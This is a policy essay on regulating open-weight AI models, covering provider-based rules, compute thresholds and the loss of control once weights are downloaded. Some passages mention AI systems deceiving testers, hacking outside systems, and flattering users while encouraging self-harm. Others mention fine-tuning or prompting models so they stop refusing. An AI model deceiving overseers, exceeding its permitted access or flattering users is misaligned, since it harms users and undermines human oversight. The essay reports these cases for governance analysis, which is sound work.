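# Governing open-weight and widely distributed AI: why rules aimed at a few providers leave gaps

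## How rules aimed at AI providers work, and what changes when the weights are published

Provider-centred rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are laws and voluntary commitments that place duties on the few companies that build or serve the strongest models. A government asks or orders those companies to test a model before release, monitor its use, fix it when something goes wrong and, if necessary, switch it off. This approach suits a model that stays on machines its maker controls much better than one that can be downloaded, because the people who run, alter and share a downloaded model may never deal with its maker.

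### Weights, and who handles them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of text, repeatedly comparing its output with the output the developers want and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it.

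People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes so that it writes better discharge letters, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

A hosted model runs on machines its users don't control. They send it text over the internet and get text back, but they never hold the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists wider research and less concentrated power among the benefits of open weights. It gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release let independent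 researchers do safety work on a system close to the best of its time.

An open-weight model can pass through several parties between training and use. The developer trains the model and decides whether to release its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, stores and distributes the weights. A hosting company might run the model for paying customers who lack the hardware. A modifier might fine-tune it and upload the result under a new name, and a deployer, such as an insurance firm, might build that version into its claims software. Anyone in this chain who offers the model to others, as a service or a download, is a provider. With a hosted model such as GPT-4o, OpenAI does most of this work itself. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models more often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across borders, which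 makes it harder to determine who is responsible for a harm.

### The case for aiming at the largest developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws for frontier AI (the most capable systems of the moment) should cover a few large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their example rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

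The case for regulating AI companies above a spending threshold starts with the cost of frontier systems. These take hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and by one count only five to ten firms in the United States produce them. Legislators who are not engineers can more easily track which companies spend a billion dollars than which models have become dangerous, and a company that split itself into smaller units to stay under the threshold would be easy to notice. A high threshold also leaves start-ups alone and lets regulators, who will have little technical expertise to spare, focus on a few companies.

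Developers also know more about the risks than their customers do. The risks that most worry Ball and Ramakrishnan, such as a model that deceives the people testing it, are likely to arise during training, when only the developer can look for them. A customer has little chance of detecting them later. Other risks come from the company itself, which may guard its research secrets badly or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the public's reliance on developers for information may be disturbing, but they expect it to last.

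A company that knows about a danger may still fail to act on it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If anything, this strengthens the case for binding duties on such companies, since a regulator would want to reach firms that ignore dangers they know about.

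To Ball and Ramakrishnan, the alternative of regulating every use seems worse. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that influences decisions about things such as jobs, loans and insurance. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

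They also compare AI with banking and medicines, which helps show where open-weight models fit. A drug does not normally become riskier because of what its manufacturer does after shipping it, so regulators examine the drug. A bank provides a continuing service, and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. A hosted model is more like the bank's service. A downloaded model is more like the drug, because the developer's later good conduct does little for the copies already released. Unlike a patient with a pill, however, someone who holds a model's weights can modify the model and distribute unlimited copies of the new version.

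Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate much of this. They find corporate trickery a less worrying objection than the possibility that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier. If that happened, they argue, rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, because the newest risks would appear there first, but those rules might not be enough. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everything else. They think strict limits on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without close coordination between states. The only measure they firmly endorse for this scenario is heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

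### Four assumptions

Rules of this kind depend on four assumptions:

- **The relevant actors are few.** A regulator with a small staff can supervise ten companies in depth. It cannot do that for a hundred thousand.
- **Someone can identify them.** A duty needs a named party to carry it.
- **They cooperate, or a government can compel them.** The party must be willing to comply, or sit within reach of a court.
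- **They keep control after release.** A duty to monitor or repair a model is empty if the company can no longer do either.

The Carnegie paper supports the first two well, at least for the frontier. Its support for the last one is mostly a forecast. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that "for the foreseeable future" frontier companies, or firms working on their behalf, will build and control the most widely deployed systems. Whether that forecast holds depends on how many people choose models they can run themselves.

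Governments' voluntary agreements with AI companies rest on the same assumptions. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the seven agreed to measures including new security testing, reports on what their systems can and cannot do, and treating model weights as core intellectual property. The last commitment suits a company that intends to keep its weights secret, but it does not help once a company has decided to publish them. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

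In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover risk mitigation, internal accountability and public transparency. Some of the sixteen were Chinese or Middle Eastern, as NCC Group's *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development* (2024) notes, so the approach was no longer purely American. But cooperation was already patchy. Four large developers had agreed at an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in England, to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised.

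In the United States, the Trump administration kept to a voluntary approach in 2026. An executive order in June set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release and expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify for review. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) objects that a voluntary review covers the laboratories cooperating today but leaves out developers that are reckless, are controlled by a foreign adversary, or later stop cooperating.

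On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models' abilities and make sure the models do not unintentionally break into computer systems. Second, an internal team should check that the monitoring works. Third, the company should bring in an independent auditor or evaluator from outside. Fourth, an independent board committee should be in charge of the whole process. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

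Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that it has no legal weight and that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed themselves to independent evaluators. The accord doesn't specify which auditors to use or which tests to run. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, is more critical. Its author worked on security agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. The accord's signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" act, which is unenforceable. The only commitment they worded with a firm "will" is to meet regularly and set standards.

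A legislature could fix the weak wording, and the accord leaves room for later laws. If Congress made all four layers compulsory, signatories would have to monitor their models in training and in service, which they could do for a hosted model. For a model whose weights they had published, they could comply fully during training but could not see what happened on other people's machines. A law can compel unwilling companies to act, but it cannot give even a willing company back control over weights that others have already copied.

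### Five controls, before and after the download

Every request to a hosted model passes through the operator's machines. This lets the operator do five things, and Casper and colleagues explain why each becomes less effective or fails once the developer has published the weights and people have their own copies.

| Control | With a hosted model | Once someone has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
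| Identify users | The operator can require an account or proof of identity, and ban an abuser | The holder needs no account with the developer and can pass copies to anyone |
| Monitor use | The operator can scan requests and answers for signs of misuse | Requests stay on machines that the developer cannot see |
| Filter | Separate software blocks harmful requests and answers | The holder can switch the filter off or never install it |
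| Correct the model | The operator can patch or replace the model for all its users | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies stay as they were |
| Withdraw it | The operator stops serving the model | The developer can take down its own copy, and the others keep working |

Many developers put safeguards both around a model and inside it. The safeguards around it are filters, separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is well worth doing because honest deployers will use it, though a dishonest one can trivially disable it. The safeguards inside the model are refusals learned in training, which are published with the weights. Fine-tuning can remove them, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for that purpose. Researchers are still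 studying how much work a developer can force an attacker to do. Modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Users get past hosted models' refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and in some of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers removed hosted models' safeguards through the fine-tuning services that the operators sell. But an operator who notices such a workaround can ban the account, tighten the filter or retrain the model. The developer of a downloaded model may never learn of the workaround, and if it does, it has no way to impose a fix.

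Some control remains after release, though. A hosting company that runs an open-weight model for customers has all five controls over its own service, even if a customer it turns away can download the same weights and run them elsewhere. Much of what a developer offers after release also still works for people who want it to. If a published model gives bad medical advice, a careful clinic will install the corrected version, but somebody who wants help with a crime will keep whichever version helps most. The loss of control therefore matters much less for accidents among well-meaning users than for deliberate misuse.

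The difference is clearest when a model has to be withdrawn. By December 2026 some members of Congress wanted certain AI companies to preserve a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company can build one for a model it hosts, but it cannot switch off copies of published weights, because they run without any connection to the developer.

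OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluation then found that the new version was excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. In the same year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked Hugging Face to remove the old one. That would have made the faulty version much harder to find, but people who had already downloaded it could have kept using and sharing it.

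GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b make a clean comparison because OpenAI developed both, and little else about its position differs apart from its control after release. It is one of a few large, well-known American providers, and it acted when outsiders reported a problem with GPT-4o. For gpt-oss-120b, the decisions that OpenAI could enforce on everyone came before publication: what to put in the training data, how hard to test the model against hostile fine-tuning, whether to try it out with a limited group first, and whether to publish the weights at all.

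## Who makes, distributes and runs open-weight models

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, first as a hosted model and eleven days later as a download. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters), which made it the largest open-weight model in the world, according to *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026). Moonshot said K3 still trailed the best closed models of that month, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Following K3 from its developer to its users shows who can see how people use such a model and who could stop them.

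### Kimi K3 on its way to the user

On 16 July Moonshot opened K3 to users of its website, its apps and its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July and said it was already preparing hosting companies for the release. Until it released the weights, Moonshot had as much control over K3 as OpenAI had over GPT-4o, and it could still have cancelled the release.

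On 27 July Moonshot uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. Hugging Face can tell when someone requests the files and can take the page down, but it can't see what people do with the files afterwards. Moonshot's documentation also links to ModelScope, a Chinese hub, so removing the weights from Hugging Face alone would not have ended distribution.

Seven hosting companies offered K3 on the day of its release through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hosts (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most charged the same price as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $15 per million output tokens. Each host controls its own service, and OpenRouter can also monitor and block the traffic it passes on. But a customer banned by one host can try another, which won't know about the ban unless the hosts share information.

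Moonshot did keep some control over the larger hosts. Willison reports that the K3 licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if they and their affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months. The licence for K2, a year earlier, only required large commercial users to display the model's name. Under the K3 terms, Moonshot should know who its biggest hosts are, and it could in principle make monitoring a condition of the agreement. The requirement doesn't cover small hosts or people who run K3 privately.

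A modifier might then fine-tune K3 and share the result, which Moonshot would see only if the modifier published it. A deployer might build K3 into a customer-service tool. The deployer knows its customers and can cut them off, but the hosting company behind the tool may see all of their requests as coming from a single account. The customers may not know they are using K3.

### The hardware for the largest models

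Anyone may download K3, but very few people can run it at home. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory. Moonshot AI's documentation page, *Kimi K3*, shows that the company stores the weights in a compact format of about four bits each, but they still take up 1.56 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need nearly fifty cards. The Dell section of Hugging Face lists one compatible Dell machine, a data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips.

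K3's design saves computing work but not much memory. Most of its layers contain 896 small networks called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time. (This is Moonshot's figure; Leung gives about 50 billion.) But the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them ready to use. Stronger compression would save memory but reduce quality somewhat, and even at two bits per weight K3 would need about 700 gigabytes.

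Someone who can't buy a suitable server can rent one from a cloud company. The cloud company knows who pays for the server and can switch it off, but it doesn't normally look at what the customer runs there, whereas a company that sells K3 by the token handles every request. A well-funded criminal group could therefore rent a server and use K3 without anyone else reading its requests. An ordinary user will find it much cheaper and easier to use a hosted version.

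So a few organisations handle K3 at the start of the chain and an unknown number use it at the end, as is broadly true of other open-weight models. How concentrated the field looks depends on whether one measures training, distribution and hosting, or control over use.

### Training

theCUBE Research reports that Hugging Face held 2.96 million public models by August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January. About 85.6 percent of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads.

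Many of these models are modified versions of a few originals. In its summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 derived from Google's models. People added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026), about twice Hugging Face's figure. Alibaba may be counting versions on other sites or using a looser definition.

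Original models of very large size come from even fewer places. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the same summer report, compares the biggest new open models in each month from January to July 2026. The biggest Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of the seven months, no original American model reached 130 billion. The exceptions included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular chips in the United States.

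Estimates of the overall Chinese share depend on what researchers count. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* gives two figures from a Stanford analysis. Hugging Face (2026) published another in its spring report, and Ma (2026) reports a South Korean think tank's count in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*.

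| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% (United States: 15.8%) | The Decoder |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | The year before the spring 2026 report | 41% | Hugging Face |
| New fine-tuned models, by the model they started from | September 2025 | 63% | The Decoder |
| New models from South Korean accounts, by the model they started from | January to August 2026 | 49.3% (United States: 35.9%) | Ma |

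The two download figures cover different periods, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads to individuals and scattered groups with no clear home country. If the total behind the 41 percent figure included those downloads, almost nothing would be left for the United States and everyone else, so it probably excludes them. The 63 percent figure covers a single month and measures which models people like to modify. Most models on the hub get few downloads, so it is a weaker measure of which ones the public uses. Ma's article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the result, although the count is South Korean.

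All of the download figures need caution. Qwen passed 3 billion downloads in a six-month period in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. But Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains. One person can generate many downloads, and so can an automated testing system that fetches the model each time it runs, while a hosting company might download a model once and serve it to a million people. Lambert and Brand (2026) try to address this by combining downloads with counts of derivatives and the share of requests that hosts process. Across about 1,500 leading open models, they find that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have since extended their lead.

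Training is less concentrated than it used to be in that more organisations now publish strong models. At the end of 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for up to 60 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. By late 2025, more than a dozen Chinese organisations were publishing strong models. Models published by individuals and scattered groups now receive a large share of downloads, but this share can overstate how far training has spread, because some of these publishers repackage models that others trained. Unsloth, a community account that is one of the largest sources of derivatives on the hub, republishes models in compressed or ready-to-fine-tune form. Many are from the Qwen family, and Alibaba and other large developers did the original training.

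### States that build on foreign models

Governments also rely on these developers. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, then Japan's largest model, partly funded by Geniac, the government's national AI programme. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Abeja, a Japanese laboratory that also received Geniac money, built its model on Qwen, as did the makers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model.

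Rakuten's dependence on DeepSeek differs from that of a company renting access to a hosted model. DeepSeek can't control Rakuten's copy or raise its price, and Rakuten can test and retrain the weights. In these respects, a Japanese ministry has more control over a model built on DeepSeek V3 than over an American model it can use only through an API.

Japan still depends on DeepSeek for the next version, though. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, or Beijing restricted what they could export, Rakuten would keep its existing model, but that model would fall behind newer ones. Rakuten's model also inherits any bias or hidden weakness from DeepSeek's training that Rakuten's own tests missed. The Rakuten case also shows how easily a model's origin can go unnoticed. If outsiders have to read configuration files to learn where a state-backed national model came from, a regulator can't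 expect to know which model every small company's product is built on.

### Distribution and hosting

Most people who publish or look for open-weight models use Hugging Face, so distribution is highly concentrated. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia said Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and that more than 200,000 companies used the site to find, test, adapt or deploy AI.

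A year earlier, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia now promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer, and that users won't need Nvidia chips to build on it or deploy through it. Nvidia expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has been asking whether the sale would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). Such questions are routine in large mergers and may not lead to any action.

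If the sale goes through, Nvidia will sell the chips that most large models run on, own the main site where people find models, and be the largest contributor of open models to that site. This raises a competition concern, because Nvidia could favour its own chips or models. The effect on safety rules is more mixed. Nvidia is a large American company that has already signed the White House accord, so the US government would find it easier to deal with than an independent hub, and it could afford more screening of uploads. But it would also earn more from chips as more people ran models, which gives it a reason to keep restrictions on downloads light. It also would not control ModelScope or copies that people already had.

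Hosting is less concentrated than distribution, since any company with suitable servers can host a published model if the licence allows it. But the servers are expensive, and customers tend to reach the hosts through a few marketplaces. One is OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe recently bought for more than $7 billion, according to Fortune.

Companies in this position also have some of the best evidence on how much people use open models. Open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for building and running web applications, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, another Wallstreetcn article. The six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese developers, according to the same article, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. Neither platform is typical of the market. Their customers are mostly software developers, who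 can switch models easily and care about price, and many people who use ChatGPT or Claude go straight to OpenAI or Anthropic. Vercel's figure therefore doesn't measure open models' share of all AI use, but it does show that a large amount of open-model use passes through companies that a regulator could identify.

### Control over use

People who run models on their own machines are the hardest to observe. *Silent Brothers*, published by SentinelLABS in January 2026, describes a search for some of them by SentinelLABS's security researchers and Censys, a company that scans the internet. The researchers looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models locally. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but the owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. The researchers scanned for 293 days and recorded every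 open installation that answered and the models it offered.

Researchers found 175,108 installations in 130 countries, on more than 4,000 separately run networks. A little over 30 percent were in China, and other leading locations included the United States, Germany and France, according to The Hacker News (2026). About half could call tools, which means the model could run code or operate other software in response to a request. At least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only the instructions that installations revealed.

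The headline number includes every installation seen over almost ten months, and 36 percent of them appeared only once. About 23,000 installations produced roughly three-quarters of all the observations. Home internet addresses also change, so the scan may have counted some computers more than once. But it missed everyone who kept Ollama's default setting or used different software. The scan therefore gives a good picture of exposed installations, but it can't show how many people run models privately, and that number could be far larger.

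Many owners of exposed machines may not know who is using their machines. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so a stranger who finds an open installation can use it to write thousands of scam emails, for instance, while the owner pays for the electricity. Even a complete list of owners would therefore leave out some users.

Investigators also cannot always find the owner of an installation. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 percent of the installations, depending on the method. The largest cloud companies hosted 32 percent and could disable an abused server. Another 32 percent were on telephone-company and home networks, where often only the owner can disable one.

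Yet these scattered machines mostly run the same few models. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 ranked first, second and third by every counting method the researchers used. Nearly half of the installations used the same compressed file format. A flaw in that format or in a popular model could therefore affect tens of thousands of machines at once, and no company could push a fix to all of them. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion", in which thousands of people are responsible for how the models run but all depend on a few developers' release decisions.

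Rules aimed at providers assume that there are a few identifiable actors. That assumption holds fairly well for training and distribution and reasonably well for hosting, but it fails for private use. How much that matters depends partly on what people can run at home. The most common models in the scan had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, so K3 is at least 200 times as large. Most downloads are also of small models. Wallstreetcn reports that, where the size is known, models under one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date and models above 100 billion for 1 percent. The users whom nobody can supervise therefore mostly have much smaller models than K3, and most people who want K3 still need a host. This provides some protection as long as small models remain much less capable than large ones.

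## Why thresholds set in training compute miss capable models

Lawmakers who want to cover only the most capable models need a way to recognise them, preferably before release. Many have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute was attractive because larger training runs had reliably produced better models for years, and regulators could track the scarce chips and electricity that those runs needed (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

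A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a standard approximation, which is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. (For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to produce an output and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.) A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights active for each token count. On Moonshot's figure of 104 billion active weights, Kimi K3 would have crossed the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Caputo puts leading models at around 15 trillion tokens in early 2025, so K3 is probably over that threshold. It would have needed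 about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

A compute threshold works only if dangerous models need more training compute than the threshold and regulators can detect training on that scale. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out much the same conditions and lists developments that could undermine each. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development, so he is looking for ways a threshold could fail.

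*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge dissertation, argued that governments had built their plans around huge, traceable training runs, and that capable models might not always depend on such runs. Kembery expected these models to become smaller, easier to hide, easier to improve with tools, easier to train on scattered machines, and more often open-weight. The evidence since then is much stronger for the predictions about small and open-weight models than for the one about training on scattered machines.

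### Capable models under 10²⁵

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes estimates of training compute and a Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are roughly eight points apart on the index.

| Model | Released | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Hosted | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
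| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Hosted | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Hosted | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Hosted | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open-weight | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open-weight | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Moonshot trained K2.5 with a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute, yet K2.5 scores 22 points higher. A rule based only on a training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4 but not K2.5. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scores about the same as K2.5 but used about 86 times the compute. Grok 4's compute figure is a guess, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But if the guess were five times too high, the ratio would still be about 17.

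A small error in estimating training compute can also determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three percent below the 10²⁵ threshold.

The table shows that compute has become a poor guide to how capable a model is, especially across models from different years. But the index measures general ability, which isn't the same as danger. Few people would now call GPT-4 dangerous, and a model that beats it may be harmless too. Finding out whether any model below 10²⁵ is dangerous requires tests of particular abilities, such as hacking.

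### How quickly the required compute falls

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, by choosing better training data, improving the training procedure or changing the model's design. For example, K3's use of experts, a design change, cuts the operations needed to train on a token to about one twenty-seventh of what using every weight would take.

Suppose training a model with a given ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the compute required falls g-fold every year. After t years the requirement is 10²⁶ / gᵗ, which reaches 10²⁵ when gᵗ = 10, or t = ln 10 / ln g. This time depends heavily on g, and estimates of g vary widely.

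In one of the best-known estimates, Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the efficiency of language models doubled every 8.4 months, as Kembery reports, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. That is about a 2.7-fold increase a year, with an interval of 1.9 to 4.8.

Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest training run by a major developer that produced a model scoring 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, after correcting for lucky guesses. A model had already passed that mark by January 2023, and by March 2025, when their data end, the compute needed had fallen 50-fold, an average of about sixfold a year. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, or around sixtyfold a year.

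Barnett gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold from several studies. The table uses both ends of that range, the sixfold figure, and an illustrative sixteenfold rate.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time for an ability to go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years |

Even within Ho and colleagues' confidence interval, the drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ could take from a year and a half to more than three and a half years.

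The faster rates are less reliable for this purpose. A score of 15 percent on MMLU-Pro is easy to reach. The first model to do so took only a little over 10²³ FLOP to train, several hundred times less than the 10²⁶ in the example, and the smallest later ones took far less. Developers can run many experiments on small models, and may find savings that don't carry over to the largest ones. The slower estimate is limited too, because it predates the reasoning models of late 2024 and what developers have learned since.

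Even if efficiency improves threefold a year, a fixed threshold goes out of date within one parliamentary term. Barnett says a regime built on thresholds would have to lower them. But each reduction would bring in more developers, many of them training ordinary models, and the threshold was originally set high to leave those developers alone. He adds that if efficiency kept improving for long enough, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a dangerous model, and rules based on compute would stop working altogether.

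Kembery cited a think tank's projection that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold each year. At that rate, someone in 2029 could match the best model of 2024 for about the price of a family car. He also warned that progress might hit unknown limits.

### Distillation

A developer can save more compute by learning from a model someone else has already trained. In distillation, the developer gives a strong model (the teacher) many questions, collects its answers and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. If the teacher is good at mathematics, its answers may include worked solutions that would have been expensive to obtain any other way. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry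 more information than the chosen words alone.

Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-style exercises written by GPT-3.5, and by 2024 a Phi model could match or beat models from Google and Meta that had about twice as many weights, according to Kembery.

Distillation also makes training compute harder to count. The model at the end of the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues measured was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. The compute figure for Minitron, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, is enough for only around 100 billion tokens of training at that size, so it evidently leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer starting from scratch would need far more, but one who can download the larger model doesn't have to train it. A threshold that counts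 only the smaller model's training will therefore miss most of the computation behind it.

Distillation is much better for catching up than for reaching an ability first, because the student model needs a teacher. The student may also do worse on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover. The operator of a hosted teacher can look for and ban customers who send suspiciously many questions, but the developer of an open-weight teacher can't see the questions. It is hard to say how much of the ability of models such as K2.5 came from distillation, because compute estimates don't show where the training data came from.

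### Gains made after training

A threshold applies to the compute a developer has used by the time of release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe in *Position* (2026) several ways users can make a model more capable after release.

A compute threshold can miss a model fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, because fine-tuning adds very little to the compute total. Goemans and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Gains of that size apply to the task in the data and are weak evidence of the model's general ability, but they may be enough for someone with one harmful task in mind.

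Users can also use more computation on each question. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024 with o1, write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. A user can have the model write a longer chain, or have it make many attempts and combine the best parts. Researchers used a version of the second approach to get a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters to perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

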